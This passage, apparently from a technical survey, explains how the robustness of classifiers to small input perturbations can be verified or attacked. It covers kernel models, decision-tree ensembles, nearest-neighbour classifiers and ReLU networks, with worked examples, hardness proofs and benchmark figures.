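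They also show that training a robust quadratic classifier is computationally hard. When some quadratic classifier makes no errors at budget ε, it is hard to find one that is nearly as accurate, even if its budget may be smaller than ε by a factor that grows more slowly than a certain power of log n. Efficient algorithms exist for this learning problem when there is no attacker.

### Kernel classifiers

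A kernel classifier scores an input by its similarity to the training points:

f(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i).

The kernel k measures similarity, and training sets the weights α_i. The Gaussian kernel is k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖₂²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. A larger γ makes the kernel narrower.

Every valid kernel is an inner product k(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z), where the feature map φ sends inputs into a Hilbert space, a possibly infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. The score is F·φ(x), where F = Σ α_iφ(x_i), so it is linear in the features. We can compute the norm of F without evaluating φ, as the square root of Σ α_iα_jk(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of training points.

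The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality with p = q = 2, now gives

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖F‖ × ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖.

The squared distance between the two feature vectors is k(x, x) + k(x + δ, x + δ) − 2k(x, x + δ). For the Gaussian kernel this equals 2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖₂²), so with a 2-norm budget of ε the score can change by at most

‖F‖ × √(2 − 2exp(−γε²)).

When the budget ε is small, the bound is approximately ‖F‖ε√(2γ) and grows in proportion to ε, as for a linear score. As ε increases further, the bound levels off at √2‖F‖.

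The bound is sound but can be very loose. A Gaussian feature vector has length 1, so the score never exceeds ‖F‖, and the bound can never certify a radius above √(ln 2/γ), about 0.83/√γ. A classifier with a single positive training point and no bias has a positive score everywhere, so its true radius is infinite, but the same limit applies to its certified radius.

A less extreme case has one feature, γ = 1 and the score exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 2)²). At x = 0 the score is 0.98, and it reaches zero at x = 1, halfway between the two training points. The true radius is 1, but the bound certifies only 0.53.

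The missing distance comes from feature vectors that no input produces. If an attacker could add any vector of norm η to φ(x), the problem would be linear again and the worst change would be exactly η‖F‖. In the example, the shortest such perturbation reaches the boundary at the midpoint between φ(0) and φ(2), which has length 0.71. No input produces this vector, because every input's feature vector has length 1.

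*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* uses this easier problem in training. For regression, the worst squared error over feature perturbations of norm η is (|y − f(x)| + η‖F‖)², which is the linear formula with a Hilbert-space norm. This is an upper bound on the error under any input perturbation that moves the feature vector by at most η. For the Gaussian kernel, these perturbations have 2-norm at most √(ln(2/(2 − η²))/γ). The paper's table has η where η² should be, so for η = 0.1 and γ = 1 it gives a radius of 0.23 instead of 0.07. The guarantee does not hold at the larger radius.

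The method was tested on Abalone, a standard dataset about shellfish, and scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Under an ∞-norm attack of 0.1, feature-space training with η = 0.1 scored 0.30, while training against ∞-norm input perturbations scored −0.11. Without an attack, feature-space training scored lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.57. Reducing η to 0.01 raised its score without an attack to 0.56 but lowered its score under attack to 0.18. The paper suggests, as a possible explanation, that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise.

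Using the slope near the input can give a tighter certificate. Hein and Andriushchenko divide the margin by the largest gradient norm within distance R, take the smaller of the quotient and R, and choose the R that makes the result largest. In the one-feature example, this certifies about 0.72 when the largest slope is computed exactly. The largest slope is hard to find with many training points, so they bound the contribution of each pair of training points separately, and they concede that the result is not very tight.

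Results from attacks are more favourable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers of handwritten Japanese characters with an ∞-norm budget of 40/255. Logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel kept only 16.2%, so the kernel alone does not explain the result.

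All of these figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Yadav and colleagues repeated the tests with an attack that does not need gradients, and found misleading gradients only in one family of approximate kernel models. They also found that narrower kernels were more robust, although the Hilbert-space bound can certify at most 0.83/√γ, which falls as the kernel narrows. Either the bound gets looser or the attacks get weaker as the kernel narrows, and no exact method is available at this scale to determine which.

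### One decision tree

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The score is constant within each leaf and jumps between leaves, so its gradient is useless to an attacker. Each comparison restricts only one feature, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. The robust radius is the distance from an input to the nearest box with a different class.

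Suppose a tree predicts "positive" if x1 ≤ 0.8. Otherwise it predicts "positive" if x2 ≤ 0.6 and "negative" if not. An attacker must raise x1 by 0.3 and x2 by 0.4 to move the point (0.5, 0.2) into the negative box. The radius is therefore 0.4 under the ∞-norm, 0.5 under the 2-norm and 0.7 under the 1-norm. If the leaf for x1 > 0.8 and x2 ≤ 0.6 were negative too, raising x1 would be enough and the radius would be 0.3 under all three norms.

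*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for finding the exact ∞-norm radius in time proportional to the number of nodes. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to every p-norm.

### Sums of stumps

Most tree-based classifiers used in practice add up the outputs of many trees. The simplest are sums of decision stumps, which are trees with a single comparison. Grouping the stumps by feature makes the score a sum of functions of one feature each. Under an ∞-norm bound, an attacker can choose the worst permitted value of each feature independently, so *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) computes the exact worst case one feature at a time.

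Under the 2-norm, the features share one budget, so changing one leaves less for the others. Suppose an attacker can cross thresholds on three features, at distances 3, 4 and 5, which lower the score by 5, 6 and 10 respectively. A 2-norm budget of 5 is enough to cross either the two nearer thresholds, since 9 + 16 = 25, or the farthest one alone, so the score can fall by at most 11. An ∞-norm budget of 5 is enough to cross all three, which lowers the score by 21.

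This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Wang and colleagues convert any knapsack problem into a stump classifier by placing the threshold for an item of weight w at distance w^(1/p), so that the p-th powers of the distances sum to the total weight. Exact verification is therefore NP-complete for every finite p above 0. The ∞-norm is easy for stumps and the 2-norm is hard, the reverse of what holds for quadratic scores. A limit on the number of changed features is also easy for stumps, because the attacker picks the features that lower the score most. For the norms that are hard for stumps, Wang and colleagues round the budget to a grid and compute a sound lower bound by dynamic programming.

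### Ensembles of deeper trees

With deeper trees, the problem is hard even for the ∞-norm. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove this in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* by reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C" can all be true at once. They build one tree for each of the m clauses. A tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and −m if it is false, so a single false clause makes the total negative. Deciding whether any input gets a positive score is therefore NP-complete, even with no limit on how far the input can be perturbed.

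Their exact method is an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the three-leaf tree above, let p1 be 1 if x1 ≤ 0.8 and 0 otherwise, let p2 do the same for x2 ≤ 0.6, and let l1, l2 and l3 mark the active leaf. The constraints are

l1 + l2 + l3 = 1, l1 = p1, l2 ≤ p2, l3 ≤ 1 − p2.

A further constraint requires the values of the active leaves to sum to a score with the wrong sign, which here forces l3 = 1 and so p1 = p2 = 0. The programme minimises the squared 2-norm of the change, 0.09(1 − p1) + 0.16(1 − p2), and the minimum is 0.25. With many trees, extra constraints keep the comparisons consistent. For example, x1 ≤ 0.5 must imply x1 ≤ 0.8.

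Kantchelian and colleagues measured how much 100 handwritten 2s and 6s had to be changed to fool different classifiers. Boosted trees and a random forest had error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, far below the 1.5% of linear classifiers, yet they were the easiest models to fool under every distance tested. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel looked the most robust of the seven standard models, but its minimum perturbations were estimated with an attack and may be too large, whereas those for the trees were exact.

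They then trained boosted trees on more than 11 million altered images, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The new model was harder to fool by changing a few pixels but easier to fool under the 1-, 2- and ∞-norms. The solver had still not finished its search on this model after a day.

Chen and colleagues replaced the integer programme with a graph. Each leaf that the attacker can reach is a point, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, they all share a common point, which is not true of shapes in general. The possible outputs of K trees therefore correspond exactly to the cliques of size K, which are sets of K leaves all joined to one another. With at most n leaves per tree and d features, checking every clique takes time of order n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller, so the method is practical only for a few trees or a few features.

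For larger models, Chen and colleagues compute a bound. The crudest version adds up the worst reachable leaf value of every tree, even if no single input reaches all those leaves. Suppose one tree outputs 2, or −1 if x1 > 0.3, and another outputs 2, or −1 if x1 < −0.3. At x1 = 0 with a budget of 0.5, the crude bound on the total is −2, but the true worst score is 1 because x1 cannot be above 0.3 and below −0.3 at once. Merging the two trees into one list of leaf pairs whose regions overlap removes the error. Chen and colleagues merge small groups of trees, then merge the results in groups, and can stop at any stage with a sound bound.

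The table gives average ∞-norm radii from their 2019 experiments on boosted trees, with features scaled from 0 to 1. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and webspam is a collection of web pages. The exact HIGGS figures are averages over 50 inputs, and all the others are averages over 500.

| Model | Attack | Exact | Clique bound | Time per input, exact | Time per input, clique bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
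| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23 s | 0.6 s |
| Digits 2 and 6, robustly trained | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.308 | 92 s | 3.7 s |
| webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| HIGGS | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |

The clique bound stays within about a third of the exact radius, but on webspam the attack overestimates the exact radius by a factor of 36. Letting the integer programme's yes-or-no variables take fractional values, a common way to get a quick bound, worked badly. It gave a bound of 0.016 for the ordinary digit model and still took half as long as solving the programme exactly.

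*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) changes the trees instead of the verifier. It prunes ensembles until thresholds on the same feature in different trees differ by more than twice the perturbation budget. An attacker can then exploit each feature in at most one tree, so attacks on different trees do not interfere. Under majority voting, every tree counts equally, so the attacker's best strategy is to flip the trees that need the smallest perturbations first. Verification takes polynomial time, and the paper reports a limited loss of accuracy.

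*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees, whose outputs are summed rather than counted as equal votes. Under the ∞-norm, the worst score is then the sum of each tree's worst leaf. But for finite p, spacing out the thresholds can't remove the difficulty, because the knapsack construction of Wang and colleagues uses only one stump per feature and already meets the spacing condition.

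Large ensembles can now also be verified quickly in the related problem of recourse, which concerns the changes a person could make to reverse an unfavourable decision. *CERBO* (2026) reports median certification times of 0.6 to 1.9 milliseconds per person and applies its certifier to boosted models of up to 1,000 trees. These times are not directly comparable with those in the table because the problem is different.

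### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the class of the closest training point. The inputs closest to a training point form that point's Voronoi cell, and an input's robust radius is its distance to the nearest cell of another class.

For Euclidean distance, the cells have flat sides. An input z + δ is at least as close to x_j as to x_i if ‖z + δ − x_j‖₂² ≤ ‖z + δ − x_i‖₂². The squared terms in δ cancel, leaving a linear constraint. Finding the distance to one cell is therefore a convex quadratic programme under the 2-norm and a linear programme under the 1- or ∞-norm. Solving one such problem for each training point of another class gives the exact radius in polynomial time.

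With a large training set that is still a lot of work, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) derives a cheaper 2-norm bound. Before x_j can become the nearest point, the input must cross the bisector between x_j and every training point x_i of the original class. The distance to one bisector is

(‖z − x_j‖₂² − ‖z − x_i‖₂²) / (2‖x_j − x_i‖₂).

For each rival point x_j, the largest of these distances over i, counting negative ones as zero, is a lower bound on the distance to the cell of x_j. The smallest of these bounds over all rival points is a certified radius.

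An even simpler certificate for a nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the input's distances to the nearest training point of the predicted class and the nearest training point of any other class. Moving the input by δ changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖₂, so the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖₂ is less than half the difference between them. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) extends this to learned distance functions by dividing half the difference by a bound on how fast the learned distance can change as the input moves.

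Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier has two positive training points, (0, 1) and (0, −1), and one negative training point, (3, 0), and the input is (0, 0). Half the gap between the input's distances to the nearest negative and nearest positive points is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The distance from the input to the bisector between either positive point and the negative point is 8/(2√10) ≈ 1.26. The exact radius is 4/3 ≈ 1.33, because the input has to cross both bisectors to change class, and the closest point at which it does so is (4/3, 0).

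If k neighbours vote, each possible set of k neighbours has its own cell, so the number of cells grows quickly. The half-gap argument still works, with the gap now being the difference between the distances from the input to its k-th and (k + 1)-th nearest training points. A perturbation smaller than half this gap cannot change which points vote.

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves that for any fixed k, the robust radius of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier shrinks to zero as the training set grows, wherever an input can have either label. This happens because a dense enough sample contains a cluster of k points with the wrong label near any such input. In the interior of regions where the label is certain, the classifier becomes robust as the training set grows. The argument for the noisy regions no longer applies if k grows at least in proportion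 to √(dn log n), where n is the number of training points and d is the dimension, because each vote then averages over many noisy labels.

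## A small ReLU network: why the formula fails

As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, the score of a ReLU network is a linear function of the input. It is therefore tempting to treat the network as a linear classifier, with its gradient at the input in place of the weights. The example network shows how this can go wrong:

f(x) = 3 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 0.5).

At (0, 0) the first unit is off and the second is on, so the score nearby is 2.5 − x1 + x2. Its gradient is (−1, 1), which has a 1-norm of 2. For an ∞-norm budget of 1, the dual-norm formula predicts a worst-case score of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which looks safe. It also predicts a robust radius of 2.5/2 = 1.25.

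The point (1, 1) is within the budget. Both units are active there, with pre-activations of 1.5 and 0.5. The score is 3 − 3 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the network predicts the wrong class.

### Solving the four linear pieces

The two hidden units switch on or off at the lines x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 − x2 = −0.5, which divide the plane into four regions, one for each on/off pattern. The score is linear in each region, so finding its minimum over the part inside the ball means minimising a linear function under linear constraints. This is a linear programme, which algorithms can solve quickly even with many variables.

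| First unit | Second unit | Score | Gradient | 1-norm of gradient | Lowest score in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 3, throughout the region |
| off | on | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| on | off | 4 − 2x1 − 2x2 | (−2, −2) | 4 | 1, at (0.5, 1) |
| on | on | 3.5 − 3x1 − x2 | (−3, −1) | 4 | −0.5, at (1, 1) |

The exact worst-case score is the lowest of the four minima, −0.5.

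The dual-norm formula works for one weight vector, but the network has four in this ball. The gradient at the origin gives the right minimum for its own piece but doesn't reflect the first unit, which is off there. Using the largest 1-norm in the table instead gives a bound of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which is sound but loose because the score does not fall at this rate all the way from the origin. Along the diagonal towards (1, 1), the score stays at 2.5 until both inputs reach 0.25, then starts to fall by 4 per unit of budget.

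For this network, the worst-case score is 2.5 − 2ε up to a budget of 0.5 and 3.5 − 4ε beyond it. The true robust radius is therefore 0.875, not 1.25.

### When the formula still holds

If no unit switches within the ball, the score is linear there and the dual-norm formula is exact. This condition is easy to check for the first hidden layer. Each pre-activation z is a linear function of the input, so it can change by at most ε times the dual norm of the unit's weights. The unit cannot switch if |z| is at least that large. In the example, both pre-activations have absolute value 0.5 and both weight vectors have 1-norm 2, so neither unit can switch at a budget of 0.25 or less.

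Between 0.25 and 0.5 the formula still gives the right answer, because the worst point happens to lie in the same piece as the origin. The gradient at the origin is not enough to establish this, so the formula can't be relied on in this range without examining the other pieces.

In a deeper network, we can repeat the test layer by layer. If no unit in the first layer can switch, the second layer's pre-activations are also linear on the ball, so we can test them in the same way. The test stops working at the first unit that can switch. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe an earlier attack that searches only a neighbourhood in which every unit keeps its state. They note that it is unclear what this method should do if a pre-activation is exactly zero at the input. A pre-activation close to zero can make the neighbourhood too small to be useful.

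### How many pieces there can be

In a network with one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, each unit switches along a flat boundary. These n boundaries divide the input space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the example network this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. With 100 units, the limit is 5,051 pieces for two inputs and about 19 trillion for ten. If there are at least as many inputs as units, every on/off pattern can occur, so 100 units looking at an image can produce 2^100 pieces, or about 10^30.

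Each further hidden layer can cut every existing piece again, much as the first layer cut the whole space. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) counts the output as a layer, so a network with l layers has l − 1 hidden ones. With at most n units in each hidden layer, the number of pieces is at most of order n^((l−1)d).

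They also give an algorithm that lists all the pieces. It cuts the input space along the first layer's boundaries and works out the linear function that each second-layer unit computes on each piece. It then cuts every piece along the second layer's boundaries, discards the empty ones and continues to the last hidden layer. Solving one linear programme per piece gives the exact worst case under the 1-norm or the ∞-norm. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the running time is polynomial in the width n, but the degree is (l − 1)d or slightly more.

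Trained networks have many pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an exact method for finding every piece that a straight line crosses, and applies it to three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. With some outliers excluded, the line from a black image to a test image crossed an average of about 2,600 pieces in one network and 14,000 in another. These counts are for a one-dimensional line, whereas a ball around an image has thousands of dimensions.

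*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that just counting the pieces is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, and that with two or more hidden layers even approximating the count is hard.

### Encoding a logical formula as a network

Even with many pieces, the worst case could be easy to find if a shortcut avoided most of them. As with tree ensembles, the evidence against a general shortcut comes from 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues show how to turn any list of 3-SAT clauses into a ReLU network.

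Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not A" becomes 1 minus the input for A. For a clause with the three values q1, q2 and q3, the hidden unit

ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

outputs 1 if all three are 0 and outputs 0 if at least one is 1. It therefore detects a false clause. Let the network's first output be 1 minus the sum of these units. When every input is 0 or 1, this output equals 1 if all the clauses are true and is at most 0 otherwise.

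Inputs between 0 and 1 would allow cheating. If every input is 0.5, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause looks true whether or not the list has a solution. A second output can detect this by adding up

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over the inputs. For x between 0 and 1, this expression equals x or 1 − x, whichever is smaller, so the total is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

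(Katz and colleagues use a different test, and it does not work as printed. For a small number e, they require ReLU(e − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + e) to be between 0 and e, which is true for every x from 0 to 1. Requiring the sum to equal e repairs the proof, because x must then be 0 or 1.)

With v variables and c clauses, the construction needs v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with this structure called SAT ReLU. It has 50 random formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, with up to 100 variables and five times as many clauses. Because the right answers are known in advance, the benchmark can expose bugs in verifiers.

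A small change turns the construction into a robustness problem with one score. Let the score be the second output plus the number of false clauses that the hidden units report:

f(x) = Σ_i [ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(2x_i − 1)] + Σ_clauses ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

The score at the input (0.5, …, 0.5) is v/2. With an ∞-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can reach exactly the inputs whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. The score is never negative on these inputs, and it reaches zero if and only if some assignment makes every clause true. A fast method for deciding whether an attacker can bring the score to zero would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

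*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that finding an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete under every p-norm, for inputs stored with a fixed number of bits. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed example by running the network on it.

Marro and Lombardi also prove that robust training belongs to a class of problems believed to be even harder. A trainer has to find parameters for which every perturbation fails, while an attacker has to find only one perturbation that works. Robust training remains hard in the worst case even for a computer that can solve any NP problem instantly, and even if the network has to be robust on only one input. They suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences.

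That explanation is plausible but unproven. The proofs use networks designed to imitate logical formulas, and Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they did not consider how likely such networks are to arise in practice. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that no method is fast on every network, but a method could still be fast on most trained networks.

### Few inputs do not make the problem easy

The 3-SAT construction needs one input for every variable, so a fast method might still exist for networks with few inputs. Enumeration is fast for two or three inputs, but its running time grows like N^d, where d is the number of inputs and N is the size of the network's description. A better algorithm might have a running time like 2^d × N². For d = 10 and N = 1,000, that is about a billion steps, compared with 10^30 for N^d.

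A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm confines the effect of d to a separate factor in this way, so that the exponent of N stays fixed. Roughly, a problem is W[1]-hard in d if such an algorithm for it would also yield one for a large family of other problems, for which researchers widely believe none exists. One of these problems is finding a clique of k points in a graph, with k as the parameter.

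Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive output anywhere is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. They start from a graph whose points have k colours and ask whether it contains a clique with one point of each colour. Their network has k inputs, one for each colour, and the value of each input selects a point of that colour.

To do this, they give every point its own whole number. Three hidden units form a narrow spike around a point's number a:

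ReLU(8(x − a) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − a)) + ReLU(8(x − a) − 1).

This equals 1 at x = a and 0 wherever x is at least 1/8 away from a. For each edge of the graph, another three units form a similar spike around the sum of its two points' numbers. Froese and colleagues choose the numbers so that no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum identifies the edge. The network's output is the total of all the spikes.

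For example, if three points of different colours have the numbers 1, 2 and 4, and edges join every pair, there are edge spikes at 3, 5 and 6. The input (1, 2, 4) then activates three point spikes and three edge spikes, so the output is 6. If we remove the edge between 2 and 4, the spike at 6 disappears and the largest possible output is 5. Subtracting 5 from the output gives a network whose maximum is 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 if it does not.

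For the same reason, no efficient algorithm can approximate the maximum within any factor, unless P = NP. Even an algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of a million would have to distinguish a positive maximum from one that is zero or negative. The result holds for ∞-norm balls, because Froese and colleagues can restrict the inputs to a box with equal sides. A certificate must also establish the sign of the worst-case score.

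With more layers, the problem moves up a hierarchy of classes, W[2], W[3] and so on, that researchers believe are successively harder. Even with a single input, a network is NP-hard to analyse if it can have any number of layers, because the digits of one number can encode many choices. The input 472, for example, can encode the choices 4, 7 and 2, which successive layers can extract one at a time.

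The Exponential Time Hypothesis assumes that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it is true, the exponent of N in any algorithm's worst-case running time has to grow at least in proportion to d when the number of layers is fixed, and at least in proportion to the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. Enumeration has an exponent of about (l − 1)d, so Froese and colleagues call it essentially optimal. These limits apply only to the worst case, so branch-and-bound methods could still skip most pieces on ordinary networks.

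### Lipschitz constants and the easier cases

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest dual norm of its gradient on any linear piece. For the example network under the ∞-norm, it is 4, the value used to get the bound of −1.5. The constant does not depend on the input, so computing it once would give a bound for every input and every budget.

Finding the piece with the largest gradient is also hard. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard and W[1]-hard with one hidden layer, for every p-norm. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating it within any factor is hard. We can see why by passing the output of the shifted clique network through one more ReLU. If there is no clique, the new output is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is zero; otherwise the constant is positive.

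These results do not apply to every kind of network. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, so the score is a convex function of the input. Froese and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant takes polynomial time to compute under the 1-norm, and 2^d times a polynomial under the ∞-norm. Under the 1-norm, only the largest entry of the gradient matters, so two linear programmes per input are enough. The ∞-norm requires the sum of the absolute entries, so the algorithm solves one linear programme for each combination of signs.

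Convexity also makes the worst-case score easy to find, because minimising a convex score over a ball is a convex problem, however many pieces the score has. The example network's output weights, −2 and −1, are both negative, so its score is concave and reaches its minimum over the ∞-norm ball at a corner. The scores at the four corners are −0.5, 0.5, 3 and 2.5, so the worst case is −0.5. With d inputs, this method takes 2^d evaluations, regardless of the number of hidden units. Most networks mix positive and negative weights, as the spikes in the clique network do, so neither shortcut applies to them.

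### Gradient attacks

The dual-norm formula also specifies a perturbation, which remains useful when the formula's prediction fails. Under the ∞-norm, an attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the input and moves each input entry by ε in the direction of the corresponding gradient entry's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient, which standard software computes in about the time of a few runs of the network.

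"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" applied the fast gradient sign method to a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on such perturbations lowered the error rate to 17.9%. Training on random changes of 0.25 up or down in every pixel lowered it only to 86.2%.

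On the example network, the sign step goes from (0, 0) to (1, −1), where the score is 0.5. This matches the formula's prediction because the path stays on the first linear piece. The match does not confirm the formula, because the prediction and the attack use the same gradient and both miss (1, 1).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each step, it moves any entry that has left the ball back to the boundary and computes a new gradient, so it can adjust when units switch. Starting from the origin, however, PGD also ends at (1, −1). The score there is lower than at any nearby point in the ball, so PGD stays there.

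Attackers therefore often begin at random points in the ball. In the example, about 28% of starting points lead to (1, 1), where the score is −0.5, and 50% lead to (1, −1). The remaining 22% are in the region where both units are off, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. Ten random starts have about a 96% chance of finding the true minimum. Calculating this chance requires knowing all the pieces, and for a large network nobody knows what share of starting points would succeed.

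Both attacks therefore bound the worst case from only one side. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that uses this limitation. Every problem in it has a counterexample, and some counterexamples are designed to be hard for PGD to find. A verifier that certifies any of the inputs probably has a bug.

Exact methods can finish on small networks, so we can measure how much attacks overestimate the distance to the nearest error. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and compared the results with the exact distance. Together, the attacks overestimated it by between 2.04% and 4.65% on average. This is much less than the error on boosted trees, which is encouraging for attack-based testing. However, an average does not bound the overestimate for any particular input, and the comparison is impossible on networks too large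 for an exact solver.

### Are networks nearly linear near an input?

Goodfellow and colleagues saw the success of the sign step as evidence that neural networks are "too linear" to resist it. They argued that designers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and that this near-linearity gives the networks the same weakness as linear classifiers. If so, the gradient at an image should be roughly the same as the gradient at the nearby adversarial example.

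Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this by following the straight line from an image to a misclassified version made with the sign step. The line crossed many linear pieces, and tended to cross more of them than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one comparison, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36 for the normally trained network, and the middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76.

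Crossing many pieces matters little if their gradients are almost the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the image with the gradient on each piece along the line. The average difference, weighted by the length of each piece, was more than 250%. They conclude that the tangent is a poor approximation and that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

The evidence against near-linearity in the literal sense is strong. The sign step can still succeed because it only has to raise the loss, and a gradient can change a lot while still pointing in a harmful direction. In the example network, the change in gradient from (−1, 1) to (−3, −1) is twice as long as the original gradient, yet increasing x1 lowers the score in both pieces.

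The example also shows that the dual-norm formula can fail even when the network is linear along the attacker's path. The network is linear between (0, 0) and (1, −1), but the formula is wrong because a unit switches elsewhere in the ball. The gradient at one point reliably gives the worst case only if the network is nearly linear in every direction.

Training can bring a network closer to this. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that lines through robustly trained networks crossed up to five times fewer pieces than lines of the same length through ordinary ones. They leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, robustness reduces their number, or something else causes both.

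### Accuracy under attack on a standard benchmark

Researchers usually report robustness on CIFAR-10 with an ∞-norm budget of 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs PGD with typical settings of 20 or 100 steps, each a tenth of the budget. Twenty such steps are enough to cross the ball. The paper also uses AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks that it describes as widely considered the most reliable test. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and a random search, which guards against misleading gradients because it doesn't use gradients.

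*Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from the public RobustBench leaderboard. Their listed accuracies under attack range from 43.21% to 70.69%, and all are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. *Auto-ART* calls the best of these models state of the art, but according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) it now ranks fifth, so the leading models score above 70.69%.

These models are also less accurate on unaltered images. In another selection of robust CIFAR-10 models, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 27% to 64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82% to 94% without an attack. Its ordinary comparison model reaches 99.44% without an attack.

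## Bounding networks with intervals and linear relaxations

Because exact minimisation is NP-complete for ReLU networks, fast verifiers compute a lower bound on the score by minimising it over a larger set that is easier to describe. According to Zhao, this is sound only if the larger set includes every combination of hidden-unit values that some input in the ball produces, though it may also include others. If the score is positive throughout the larger set, it is positive throughout the ball.

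### Intervals, layer by layer

The simplest such set is a box. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose input i of a layer can move by at most r_i on either side of a midpoint m_i. A unit with weights w and bias b then has a pre-activation between

w·m + b − Σ_i|w_i|r_i and w·m + b + Σ_i|w_i|r_i.

ReLU(z) never decreases as z increases, so applying it to both limits of z gives the range of the unit's output. These ranges are the inputs to the next layer, and the calculation repeats for each layer up to the score. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the procedure, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

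In the first layer every r_i equals ε, so the sum is ε‖w‖_1. This is the dual-norm formula, and it gives exact limits for each unit considered separately. In the example network with ε = 1, the two pre-activations range from −2.5 to 1.5 and from −1.5 to 2.5, so the units output at most 1.5 and 2.5. The score is therefore at least 3 − 2 × 1.5 − 2.5 = −2.5, although the true worst case is −0.5. At ε = 0.7 the largest outputs are 0.9 and 1.9, and the bound is 3 − 1.8 − 1.9 = −0.7. The true worst case is 0.7, so the prediction is safe, but the interval bound is too loose to certify it.

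The error arises because no single input produces both extremes. At ε = 1, the first unit outputs 1.5 only at (1, 1), where the second outputs 0.5, and the second outputs 2.5 only at (1, −1), where the first outputs 0. A box contains every combination of values within its limits, so it loses the dependence between units that share inputs.

Intervals are loose even without ReLUs. If two units both output x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors build up with depth.

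### Two lines around each ReLU

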